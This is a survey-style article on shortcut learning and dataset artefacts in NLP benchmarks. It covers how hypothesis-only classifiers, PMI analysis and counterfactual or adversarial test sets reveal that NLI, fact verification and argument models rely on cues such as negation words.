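# Shortcut learning and dataset artefacts in sentence-pair and reading comprehension benchmarks

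## The tasks, the datasets and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning models to learn rules that give correct answers on a benchmark but fail on other examples of the same task. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with known answers, on which researchers compare models. In natural language processing, many of the best-studied cases come from benchmarks that pair two texts, either two sentences or a passage and a question. Such a benchmark may be meant to test whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, but a model can often get a good part of the score from a much simpler cue, such as the presence of the word "not". These cues usually get into the data while people are writing or collecting the examples, and researchers call them artefacts. Benchmark scores are often used as evidence that a model understands language, so it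 matters how much of a score depends on artefacts.

### The tasks and their datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", while "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road". Both pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The premises are photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to go with them. The contradiction label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same photo. Without it, a sentence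 about a boat sinking in the Pacific would not contradict one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, because the two could describe different events.

SNLI contains only descriptions of visible scenes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which uses the same writing procedure but covers ten genres, from telephone calls to government reports. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so the test data are split into a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

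Paraphrase identification also involves two sentences, but the relation between them is symmetrical. The task is to decide whether they mean the same thing. The website Quora released a large set of question pairs for this task, known as QQP. The Center for Data Innovation gives an example of a duplicate, pairing "Should I learn Python or Java first?" with a longer question about which of the two languages to begin with. The copy of QQP on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, includes a pair that does not count as a duplicate: "What is a good text editor?" and "What are the best text editor plugins?"

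Reading comprehension tasks come in two main formats. In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of the passage. For example, given a paragraph on the weather and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", a system has to mark the word "gravity". This example comes from the *SQuAD* paper (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers created the dataset by writing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighting the answers. In the multiple-choice format, the system picks the answer from a short list. A passage might describe a girl who missed her bus and walked to school in the rain, and the question might ask why her coat was wet, with the rain, a river and a spilt drink as options. *RACE* (2017) takes its multiple-choice passages and questions from examinations.

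Sentiment analysis has one input and usually two labels. "A warm, funny film" is positive, and "two hours of tedium" is negative. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews, while IMDb consists of whole reviews. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), experts wrote the SST text and lay writers wrote the IMDb reviews, which are much longer.

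| Dataset | Task | Text | Size | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | NLI | photo captions; crowdworkers' hypotheses | 570,152 pairs | accuracy |
| MNLI | NLI | ten genres of English; crowdworkers' hypotheses | about 433,000 pairs | accuracy (matched, mismatched) |
| QQP | paraphrase | questions from Quora | 404,290 pairs in the public labelled set | accuracy and F1 |
| SQuAD | span extraction | 536 Wikipedia articles; crowdworkers' questions | 107,785 questions | exact match and F1 |
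| SST-2 | sentiment | sentences from film reviews | 67,349 training, 872 development, 1,821 test | accuracy |
| IMDb | sentiment | whole film reviews | 50,000 labelled reviews | accuracy |

The QQP figure comes from *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset* (2019), and the SST-2 figures come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023).

Accuracy is the share of examples a model labels correctly, and it misleads when one label is much more common. About 63% of the public QQP pairs are non-duplicates, so a program that always answers "not duplicate" is right about 63% of the time. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P*+*R*), where precision *P* is the share of the model's "duplicate" answers that are right and recall *R* is the share of true duplicates it finds. The same program scores zero on F1 because it finds no duplicates. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues,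 2018), a collection of nine language tasks that includes QQP, MNLI and SST-2, therefore reports both accuracy and F1 for QQP.

SQuAD uses the same F1 formula to measure word overlap between the predicted and reference answers. If the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a system predicts "monsoon trough", the exact match score is 0. F1 ignores articles, so the reference has four words. Both predicted words are correct (precision 1) and they cover two of the four reference words (recall 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

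### Why a random split hides a shortcut

Researchers usually create training and test sets by shuffling a collection of examples and splitting it in two. The test data are then in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced both sets. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this as P_train(*X*, *Y*) = P_test(*X*, *Y*), where *X* stands for the inputs and *Y* for the labels. When the two distributions differ, the test data are out-of-distribution.

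Testing on held-out data exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples. A model that relies on a pattern found throughout the dataset can still score well, because the test data contain the same pattern. Bowman and colleagues kept each caption within one part of SNLI, and Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD by article, so that test passages are new to the model. Even with these more careful splits, the crowdworkers' writing habits appear in both the training and test sets.

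The ten sentence pairs below are enough to show the effect. Each premise has one hypothesis that follows from it and one that contradicts it. The examples include no neutral pairs.

| Premise | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep on the porch. | An animal is sleeping. | The dog is not asleep. |
| Two boys are swimming. | There are boys in the water. | The boys are not swimming. |
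| The train is late. | The train is behind schedule. | The train is not late. |
| Anna sold her car. | Anna sold a vehicle. | Anna did not sell her car. |
| The museum is closed today. | The museum is shut today. | The museum is not closed today. |

Every contradiction contains "not" and no entailment does. Suppose we train a model on the pairs from three of the five premises and test it on the four pairs from the other two. A model that answers "contradiction" when a pair contains "not", and "entailment" otherwise, gets all four right, whichever two premises are held out. A model that uses the meaning of the sentences also gets all four right, and adding ten thousand more pairs of the same kind would still leave the two models with equal scores.

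The cue can also be reversed, so that "not" appears in the entailed sentences instead of the contradictory ones. "The window is open" entails "The window is not closed" and contradicts "The window is closed"; "The room is empty" entails "The room is not full" and contradicts "The room is full". On these four pairs the "not" rule scores zero, while a model that reads for meaning still scores four. A model that had learned nothing would score about two, so a zero suggests reliance on the cue. On a balanced test set without the word "not", the rule would always answer "entailment" and score half, and that result alone would look the same as guessing.

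In real corpora, a cue word appears with a label more often than expected by chance, but not always, and a trained model combines many cues. Scores therefore tend to fall only part of the way and are harder to interpret.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

Most of the later literature starts from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but does not carry over to harder conditions, such as those of real use. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing the set of all possible rules. Some rules solve the training data, and some of those also solve an in-distribution test. A shortcut does both but fails on out-of-distribution data, where the intended solution still works.

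Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example that uses pictures. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network with three fully connected layers learns to classify them and does well on new images with the same layout. When the positions no longer match the shapes, its accuracy falls to chance because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons are smaller, and the training images alone don't determine whether the intended rule is shape, location or pixel count. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer. People will agree on shape for stars and moons, but they are more likely to disagree about the intended rule in a language task.

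Li and colleagues define this formally. A feature *b* is irrelevant to the task if it occurs equally often with every label *y*, so that P(*b* | *y*) = P(*b*). It is biased if it is irrelevant in the true distribution but predictive in the distribution the dataset was drawn from. In the ten pairs above, "not" occurs in half of all hypotheses and in every contradiction, so P(*b*) is 0.5 and P(*b* | contradiction) is 1.

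The true distribution is hard to define because, as Wang and colleagues remark about a small diagnostic set of their own, NLI has no natural input distribution. Premise-hypothesis pairs don't occur naturally, so nobody can count how often "not" goes with contradiction outside a dataset. Even if such a count were possible, it might well show some correlation, since negation is part of what sentences mean. This is partly why researchers disagree about which correlations to call "spurious".

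The definition also depends on which out-of-distribution test is chosen. Geirhos and colleagues say a good test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined correct solution, and be hard for most current models. The third criterion is sensible for researchers with limited time, but it favours tests that models fail. A low score on a test chosen this way is evidence that a weakness exists, but poor evidence of how common it is.

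### Artefacts, overfitting, contamination and social bias

An artefact is a property of a dataset and exists whether or not anyone trains a model on it. An early release of QNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, had an artefact that let a model solve an easier problem than the intended one, and Wang and colleagues replaced the data. A shortcut is a rule that a particular model follows. Examining the data can show that a cue predicts the label, but showing that a model relies on the cue requires an experiment on the model.

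Overfitting, unlike shortcut learning, shows up on an ordinary test set. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on word-level features of SNLI, and its accuracy was 99.7% on the training pairs but 78.2% on the test pairs. The logistic regression model of Rajpurkar and colleagues had an F1 of 91.7% on SQuAD's training questions and 51.0% on the development questions. These gaps come from regularities found only in the training examples, whereas a shortcut produces no such gap because it relies on a regularity that also holds in the test set.

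Contamination occurs when benchmark items get into a model's training data, so that the model may repeat an answer instead of working it out. The "not" rule would still work on a new pair written by the same crowdworkers, but a memorised answer would not help there. Researchers need separate tests to tell contamination from shortcut learning, particularly for models whose training data nobody outside the company can inspect.

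Much of this literature calls artefacts and shortcuts "bias", which can be confused with social prejudice. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in a footnote to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* that they mean a model's systematic errors, not social or cultural prejudice. The two can coincide. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to favour men and could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. But they attribute only some unfair automated decisions to shortcuts, and some shortcuts, such as the "not" rule, are not unfair to anyone.

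A dataset can contain an artefact that a model may have no way to use. According to *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets* (2019), Quora's first sample contained far too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of them pairs of "related questions". The paper's hypothesis is that this sampling left patterns in the data that make it possible to predict labels without comparing meanings. Of the 537,933 distinct questions, 111,780 appear in more than one pair, and one appears in 158. If repeated questions are more common under one label, counting how often each question appears in the whole dataset predicts the label, but a model that receives one pair at a time cannot do this. The artefact then offers little or no shortcut, although during training the model might still learn that certain often-repeated questions tend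 to come with one label.

NLI models behave as if they had learned something close to the rule "if the hypothesis is a piece of the premise, answer entailment", although their training data offer few pure examples of it. Williams and colleagues found that only 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses (2.5% in SNLI) are their premise with some words deleted. Du and colleagues report steep drops on HANS, a challenge set whose examples make rules of this type fail. The behaviour may come from partial overlap between the sentences, which is more common than outright deletion, or from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. It counts as a shortcut because it fails out of distribution, but it adds little to the benchmark score, and cleaning the dataset might not remove it.

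### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted language models

How a dataset artefact comes to affect a model's behaviour depends on the type of model. Up to about 2020, the typical model tested on these benchmarks was a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa. Such a model is trained first on large amounts of general text and then on the benchmark's own training set, which for MNLI contains 392,702 labelled pairs. This second stage adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error, and relying on a cue word reduces the error quickly. Du and colleagues note that models tend to pick up such easy features early in training. A large language model (LLM) usually gets the task in a prompt, with an instruction and perhaps a few solved examples, and its weights do not change. Song and colleagues distinguish "acquired" shortcuts, which the model picks up from the solved examples in the prompt, from "instinctive"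 ones, which come from pre-training or from instruction tuning (later training on many tasks phrased as instructions). An artefact in the benchmark's training set can reach an LLM if someone copies examples from that set into the prompt, or if the instruction-tuning data already included the set. Other instinctive preferences, such as one for the first or last option in a list, do not come from the benchmark.

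The difference between fine-tuning and prompting helps explain two findings on model size that seem to conflict. Du and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better and depend less on artefacts, while Song and colleagues conclude that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts. The survey by Du and colleagues has "large language models" in its title but deals mainly with fine-tuned models of under a billion parameters. Song and colleagues cover prompted models, and they favour the explanation that a larger LLM is better at learning a new mapping from the examples in its prompt, including a bad one.

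Researchers still evaluate new models on the old datasets. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, tests LLMs on the development sets of SNLI and MNLI. For an encoder fine-tuned on the training set of the same corpus, SNLI's development set and the matched half of MNLI's are in-distribution by construction. The mismatched half of MNLI's is not, because its five genres do not appear in the training set. For a prompted LLM, researchers often cannot tell whether either development set is in-distribution, because the distribution of many models' training data is not public.

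## Clues in the hypothesis and what a hypothesis-only test proves

The crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses left cues much like the "not" in the ten invented pairs above, but weaker and far more varied. The cues come from how Bowman and colleagues set up the task. They gave each worker a photo caption, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailed, neutral and contradictory hypotheses. Since every premise has one hypothesis of each kind, the premise alone carries almost no information about the label, so any cue contained in a single sentence has to be in the hypothesis.

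### What the workers wrote

Someone who has to invent three sentences for each of many captions will look for methods that work every time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found traces of several such methods. One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker counted the people and left out their sex: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added that the woman was selling the sticks to provide for her family, which the caption neither confirms nor rules out. For the contradiction, the worker used "not", writing that the woman is not taking money for any of her sticks.

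Hypotheses with the same label share wording patterns across the corpus. Entailed hypotheses replace specific words with generic ones ("animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar") and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives, and reasons or purposes. Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" or "never", or an activity such as sleeping that rules out whatever the caption describes. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

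Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Workers seem to have made some entailments by cutting words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Length predicts the label less well in MNLI, which has ten genres.

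Two of these habits may come from the instructions, which illustrated the task with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. In the sample neutral caption, puppies run "to catch a stick", and workers often used purpose clauses like this to make neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. The match is suggestive, but it could also arise because many of the photos show dogs and outdoor scenes. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving a second group of workers a different example.

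To find the typical words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class, in the training set:

PMI(*word*, *class*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *class*) / ( *p*(*word*) × *p*(*class*) ) ]

The numerator is the probability that the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they were independent. If they are independent, the PMI is log 1, which is 0. In the ten invented pairs, "not" occurs in all five contradictions and nowhere else, so its PMI with contradiction is log(0.5/0.25), or log 2.

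The raw formula overrates rare words. A word that occurs three times, always in a contradiction, gets the highest possible score even if this happened by luck. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. The rare word then has counts of 100, 100 and 103 for the three classes, and its PMI is close to zero. A word with 3,000 contradictions and 300 examples of each other class has smoothed counts of 3,100, 400 and 400, and it still stands out. (A later section takes up a significance test that improves on this measure.)

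None of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictions, so no single word accounts for much of the corpus. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, looked for patterns of up to three words with gaps between them. Of the SNLI hypotheses containing a phrase that starts with "A" and ends two words later with "outdoors" and a full stop, 95.9% are entailments. Of the hypotheses that mention "video games", 85.2% are contradictions. A classifier that used only multi-word patterns labelled 64.4% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 60.2% for one that used single words.

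### How far the hypothesis alone gets a classifier

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple text classifier, on the hypotheses alone. FastText treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, against 35.4% and 35.2% for the most frequent label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

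The paper concludes that artefacts are enough to classify two thirds of SNLI, but some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If the classifier gets a share *k* of the items right from cues and guesses among three labels on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. An accuracy of 0.67 then gives a *k* of about 0.5, and MNLI's 53.9% gives about 0.3. These figures are rough because real classifiers weigh many faint cues, but they estimate the share of each corpus that can be classified from cues better than raw accuracy does.

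Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to sort the test sets. The items it got right became the "easy" subset and the items it got wrong became the "hard" subset. They trained three strong NLI models of the time on full pairs and scored them on both. The best of the three, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), had an accuracy of 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. With 67% of the items easy and 33% hard, its overall accuracy should be

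0.67 × 93.4 + 0.33 × 72.7 = 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6,

which agrees with the reported 86.5% apart from rounding. On the matched half of MNLI, DIIN scored 87.6% on easy items and 64.1% on hard ones.

Gururangan and colleagues infer that such models "rely heavily" on artefacts in the hypothesis. The gap of about 21 points suggests some reliance, but it is hard to say how much. An item counts as hard when its cues mislead the classifier, so the cues are still present in the hard subset and lower the score of any model that uses them. Gururangan and colleagues similarly note that filtering out every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and make it a cue for those labels. Mislabelled and ambiguous pairs are also likely to end up in the hard subset, and they lower the score of any model, including one that uses no cues.

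The 72.7% is also evidence in DIIN's favour, because a model that had learned exactly the fastText rule would get every hard item wrong. Later models do better still. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 82.7% on the same hard subset and 91.7% on the whole test set. These figures imply about 96% on the easy items, roughly 13 points higher than on the hard ones.

The gap reappears on a stricter subset collected by Liu and colleagues, in which every strong pattern in the hypothesis points to the wrong label. In one item, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat ring, and it entails a hypothesis that mentions a gentleman "with no chest hair". In the training set, "no" appears with the contradiction label 82.7% of the time. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this subset and 98.9% on items whose patterns all point to the right label.

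### Datasets with other kinds of hypotheses

If the writing task produced the cues, datasets whose hypotheses were created differently should have fewer of them. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets. Workers wrote the hypotheses from scratch for only two of them, SNLI and MNLI. For five others, people judged pairs that a program, or less often another person, had put together. The remaining three were "recast": researchers used rules to convert data from another language task into premise-hypothesis pairs.

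| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Pairs | Hypothesis-only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | workers wrote them | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI | programs generated them; people judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail | science questions turned into statements; people judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
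| SICK | rules altered existing sentences; people judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions; people judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | one adjective added or removed; people judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | recast: templates about participants in an event | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | recast: one word replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | recast: a pronoun replaced by a noun | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

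The classifier beat the majority class on six of the ten datasets. The gains on SNLI and MNLI, about 35 and 20 points, fit the idea that the task of writing hypotheses introduces the cues. But the gain on SPR, whose hypotheses came from templates, was 21 points, and Poliak and colleagues see no clear trend by how the datasets were built. Dataset size also confounds the comparison. The four datasets on which the classifier only matched the majority class are the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, and a neural network may need more examples than that to learn faint cues.

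The cues differ in type and strength. FN+ tests paraphrase by replacing one word in a sentence, and the wrong replacements often break the grammar, as when "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues examined 200 hypotheses by hand and found that most of the entailed ones were grammatical and most of the others were not, so a model could do well by checking grammar.

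The hypothesis-only classifier also outscored the best published result on SPR, 80.6%, which came from a model that used both sentences. SPR's hypotheses state properties of the participants in an event, such as "experts were sentient" or "the campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these two without reading the premise, from the general knowledge that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Such items are a poor test of inference from a premise, but it would be odd to call what the classifier learned from them just a quirk of the dataset.

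### Fact verification and argument

Two studies from 2019 found the same weakness in related tasks, and both then tested full models with the cue neutralised. A fact verification system receives a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) gave BERT only the claims from FEVER, a widely used dataset for this task. BERT scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the majority class, and came within about 8 points of a leading system that used the evidence.

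Annotators wrote FEVER's false claims by altering true ones, and negation was an easy way to do it. Schuster and colleagues ranked word pairs by local mutual information, *p*(*w*, *l*) × log[*p*(*l* | *w*)/*p*(*l*)] for a phrase *w* and a label *l*. This is PMI multiplied by how often the phrase and label occur together, so rare phrases rank lower without smoothing. "Did not" ranked first for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences in the training set are in claims with that label. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" follow the same pattern.

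World knowledge could also explain part of the score, since a system may have learned elsewhere that a claim is false. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word vectors learned from a large body of text and once with random vectors, which carry no prior knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learned vectors and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the advantage over 33.3% comes from patterns in the claims.

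For the test of full models they built a "symmetric" set, in which each claim appears once with each label. A claim that Aristotle spent time in Athens gets a counterpart with invented evidence, and crossing the two gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: he studied in Athens | Evidence: he never went there |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: he spent time in Athens | supports | refutes |
| Claim: he did not visit Athens | refutes | supports |

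No phrase in the claim can predict the label in this test, so a system that uses only the claim scores 50%. Three systems trained on FEVER with the evidence scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on ordinary supported and refuted claims, but only between 55.9% and 58.7% on this test. Reliance on the claim's wording may not explain the whole drop. The invented evidence often contradicts the facts, and BERT's pre-training data included Wikipedia, so a system that relies on its background knowledge over the evidence would also fail on these pairs.

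On ordinary FEVER data, the evidence still improves accuracy by a large margin. According to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa's accuracy is 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with both texts. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, which are also datasets of claims, the model given only the claim scored higher than the model given both texts. The second text in those datasets is not evidence for or against the claim, so it does little to help a model classify it.

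In the argument reasoning task, a system receives a claim and a reason and picks which of two statements connects them. Given the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason that people can choose not to use Google, the correct statement, called the "warrant", is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The incorrect one is that all other search engines redirect to Google. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, concluded that nobody could solve the task by looking at individual words and phrases.

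Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average of untrained people. When they trained BERT on the two statements alone, without claim or reason, its best run reached 71%. The strongest single cue was the word "not", which occurs in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of all items. Choosing that statement is right in 61% of those items. A system that used only this rule and guessed on the rest would score about 57% on the whole dataset. It would do barely better than chance on the test set, because the rule is right in only 52% of the items it applies to there. Most of the 71% must therefore come from a combination of other cues.

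Niven and Kao account for the last six points by adding the gains from two more experiments. The best run rose by four points when BERT also received the reason, and by two when it received the claim instead. This sum is unconvincing because it compares only the best of 20 runs in each condition. In the median run, adding the reason lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 57.4%.

Their adversarial test set is much stronger evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, so that the other statement becomes correct. A system that ignores the claim picks the same statement in both copies and is right exactly once, so it scores 50%. BERT averaged 50.4%, with a best run of 53.3%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". On this dataset, the result is hard to interpret any other way, unless BERT understood the arguments and went wrong only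 on the negated claims.

The earlier team had nearly made the same discovery. They added mirrored copies to the training data, saw their neural models' accuracy drop to chance, and took this as a sign that the task requires real reasoning. Niven and Kao attribute the drop to the mirrored copies cancelling out the cues.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Researchers now often generate datasets with LLMs, which are cheaper than crowdworkers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 86% on Mistral's hypotheses, 91% on Llama-2's and 96% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

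The models repeated phrases far more than people did. "Swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Otherwise, the models' strategies seem similar to people's, with generic nouns for entailment, feelings and intentions for neutral, and negation or an incompatible activity for contradiction. The overlap is close enough that a BERT classifier trained on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, 16 points more than on new human ones.

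The sample sentences in the instructions affected these hypotheses too. In GPT-4's data, 97% of the hypotheses containing "outdoors" are entailments, and in Mistral's, 91% of those containing "couch" are contradictions. Both words come from the examples about the two dogs. Proebsting and Poliak link this to LLMs' known tendency to copy from their prompts.

Correct labels were no protection. In a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The experiment covers models from 2023, one prompt and no filtering of the output, so it doesn't establish how newer models would do, or how much a request for more variety would help. (A later section considers whether current LLMs rely on hypothesis cues when they answer NLI questions.)

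### From a successful classifier to a claim about other models

Researchers often treat a strong hypothesis-only score as a reason to dismiss every model trained on the same dataset, a practice Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) criticise in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The argument for doing so has five steps, some weaker than others.

1. The classifier beats the majority class on held-out data, so the hypotheses contain features that predict the label. This is sound. It does not reveal which features they are, as the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes.
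2. The features are artefacts. This is true of most of what researchers found in SNLI and FEVER, but SPR rewards knowledge of the world.
3. A model trained on full pairs can learn the same features. It can, because it receives the same hypotheses with the same labels.
4. It does learn them. This is likely, since they reduce the training error, and the gap between easy and hard items supports it. But the full pair also offers better evidence, so the model may learn to give the cues less weight than a classifier that has nothing else.
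5. It answers from those features and ignores the premise. This does not follow. The hypothesis-only classifier is a separate model, and its score is a fact about the data.

Accuracy scores on SNLI contradict the general claim that models trained on full pairs ignore the premise. A model that ignored the premise could score no higher than the best possible hypothesis-only model. Srikanth and Rudinger's RoBERTa scored 70% when trained on the hypothesis alone and 91% when trained on the full pair. Unless a much better hypothesis-only classifier exists, the full-pair model must be using the premise on at least a fifth of the items. The scores don't show how it handles the other items, where the cue in the hypothesis and the premise usually point to the same label.

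Finding out requires changing the input to separate the two. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for language models that judge why an AI agent failed at a task. Its test moves a cue to a different place in the record of the agent's run and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the judge's answer comes from the cue.

Srikanth and Rudinger instead kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. They picked SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were most likely to contain cues. In one item, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the original premise places them in a green field. The new premise moves them to the Sahara, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone will still answer "contradiction".

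They edited 300 SNLI items in this way, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, gave the new correct label in 73% of cases on average. The word-counting model, given the same full pairs, scored only 16%, so the edits had not made the answer obvious from the words alone. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, RoBERTa was right in only 42% of cases, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. This may be because neutral hypotheses contain invented details, which the model still associates with "neutral" even after the premise has been rewritten to confirm them.

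Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, reached a less favourable result with an automatic test. They took pairs that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer. Two unrelated sentences are normally neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer almost every time. Models trained on RTE, a small and older NLI dataset, did so in at least 97% of cases, but those trained on MNLI did so in only 47% to 82%.

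The lowest figure comes from a model that had hardly learned the task. Its ordinary accuracy on MNLI was 60.9%, about the same as the best hypothesis-only classifiers. Without that model, the range is 64% to 82%, so well-trained models still often kept an answer of "entailment" or "contradiction" when the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis. DeBERTa-large, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.3%, did so in 31% of cases.

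The two studies are compatible, partly because they use different datasets. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because only 70% of the 50 swapped pairs they checked by hand were neutral. In SNLI, both sentences are taken to describe the same photo, so a sentence about a man at a chalkboard contradicts one about a person walking over rough ground. The studies also changed the premises in different ways. Srikanth and Rudinger wrote new premises that bear on the hypothesis, as premises in the training data do. Random premises were rare in the training data, because MNLI's workers wrote even the neutral hypotheses with the premise in front of them. A model might use relevant premises well and still rely on the hypothesis when the premise doesn't help.

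A result from Elazar and colleagues also supports this reading. When they added randomly paired sentences, labelled neutral, to the training data of the T5-large model, the share of cases in which it changed its answer rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. However, the model may have learned only to recognise unrelated sentences, and may still use hypothesis cues on ordinary pairs.

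Across the study's ten datasets, models usually used the whole input when the partial-input score was low, but a high score predicted little about whether they did. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, almost always changed their answer after a swap, although question-only models (explained in a later section) had scored very well on it.

### What a failed test leaves open

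A hypothesis-only classifier that does no better than the majority class might seem to clear a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show with an artificial example why it doesn't. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination of the two gives away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
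|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with every label, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis or only the premise learns nothing from it. A model that receives both can look up the answer in the table and score 100% without using the rest of the text.

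Nobody puts code words in a real dataset, but Feng and colleagues also looked for cues of this type in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypotheses was 70.1% accurate. When they added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model got wrong, and those items would have been treated as free of easy cues in a hard subset.

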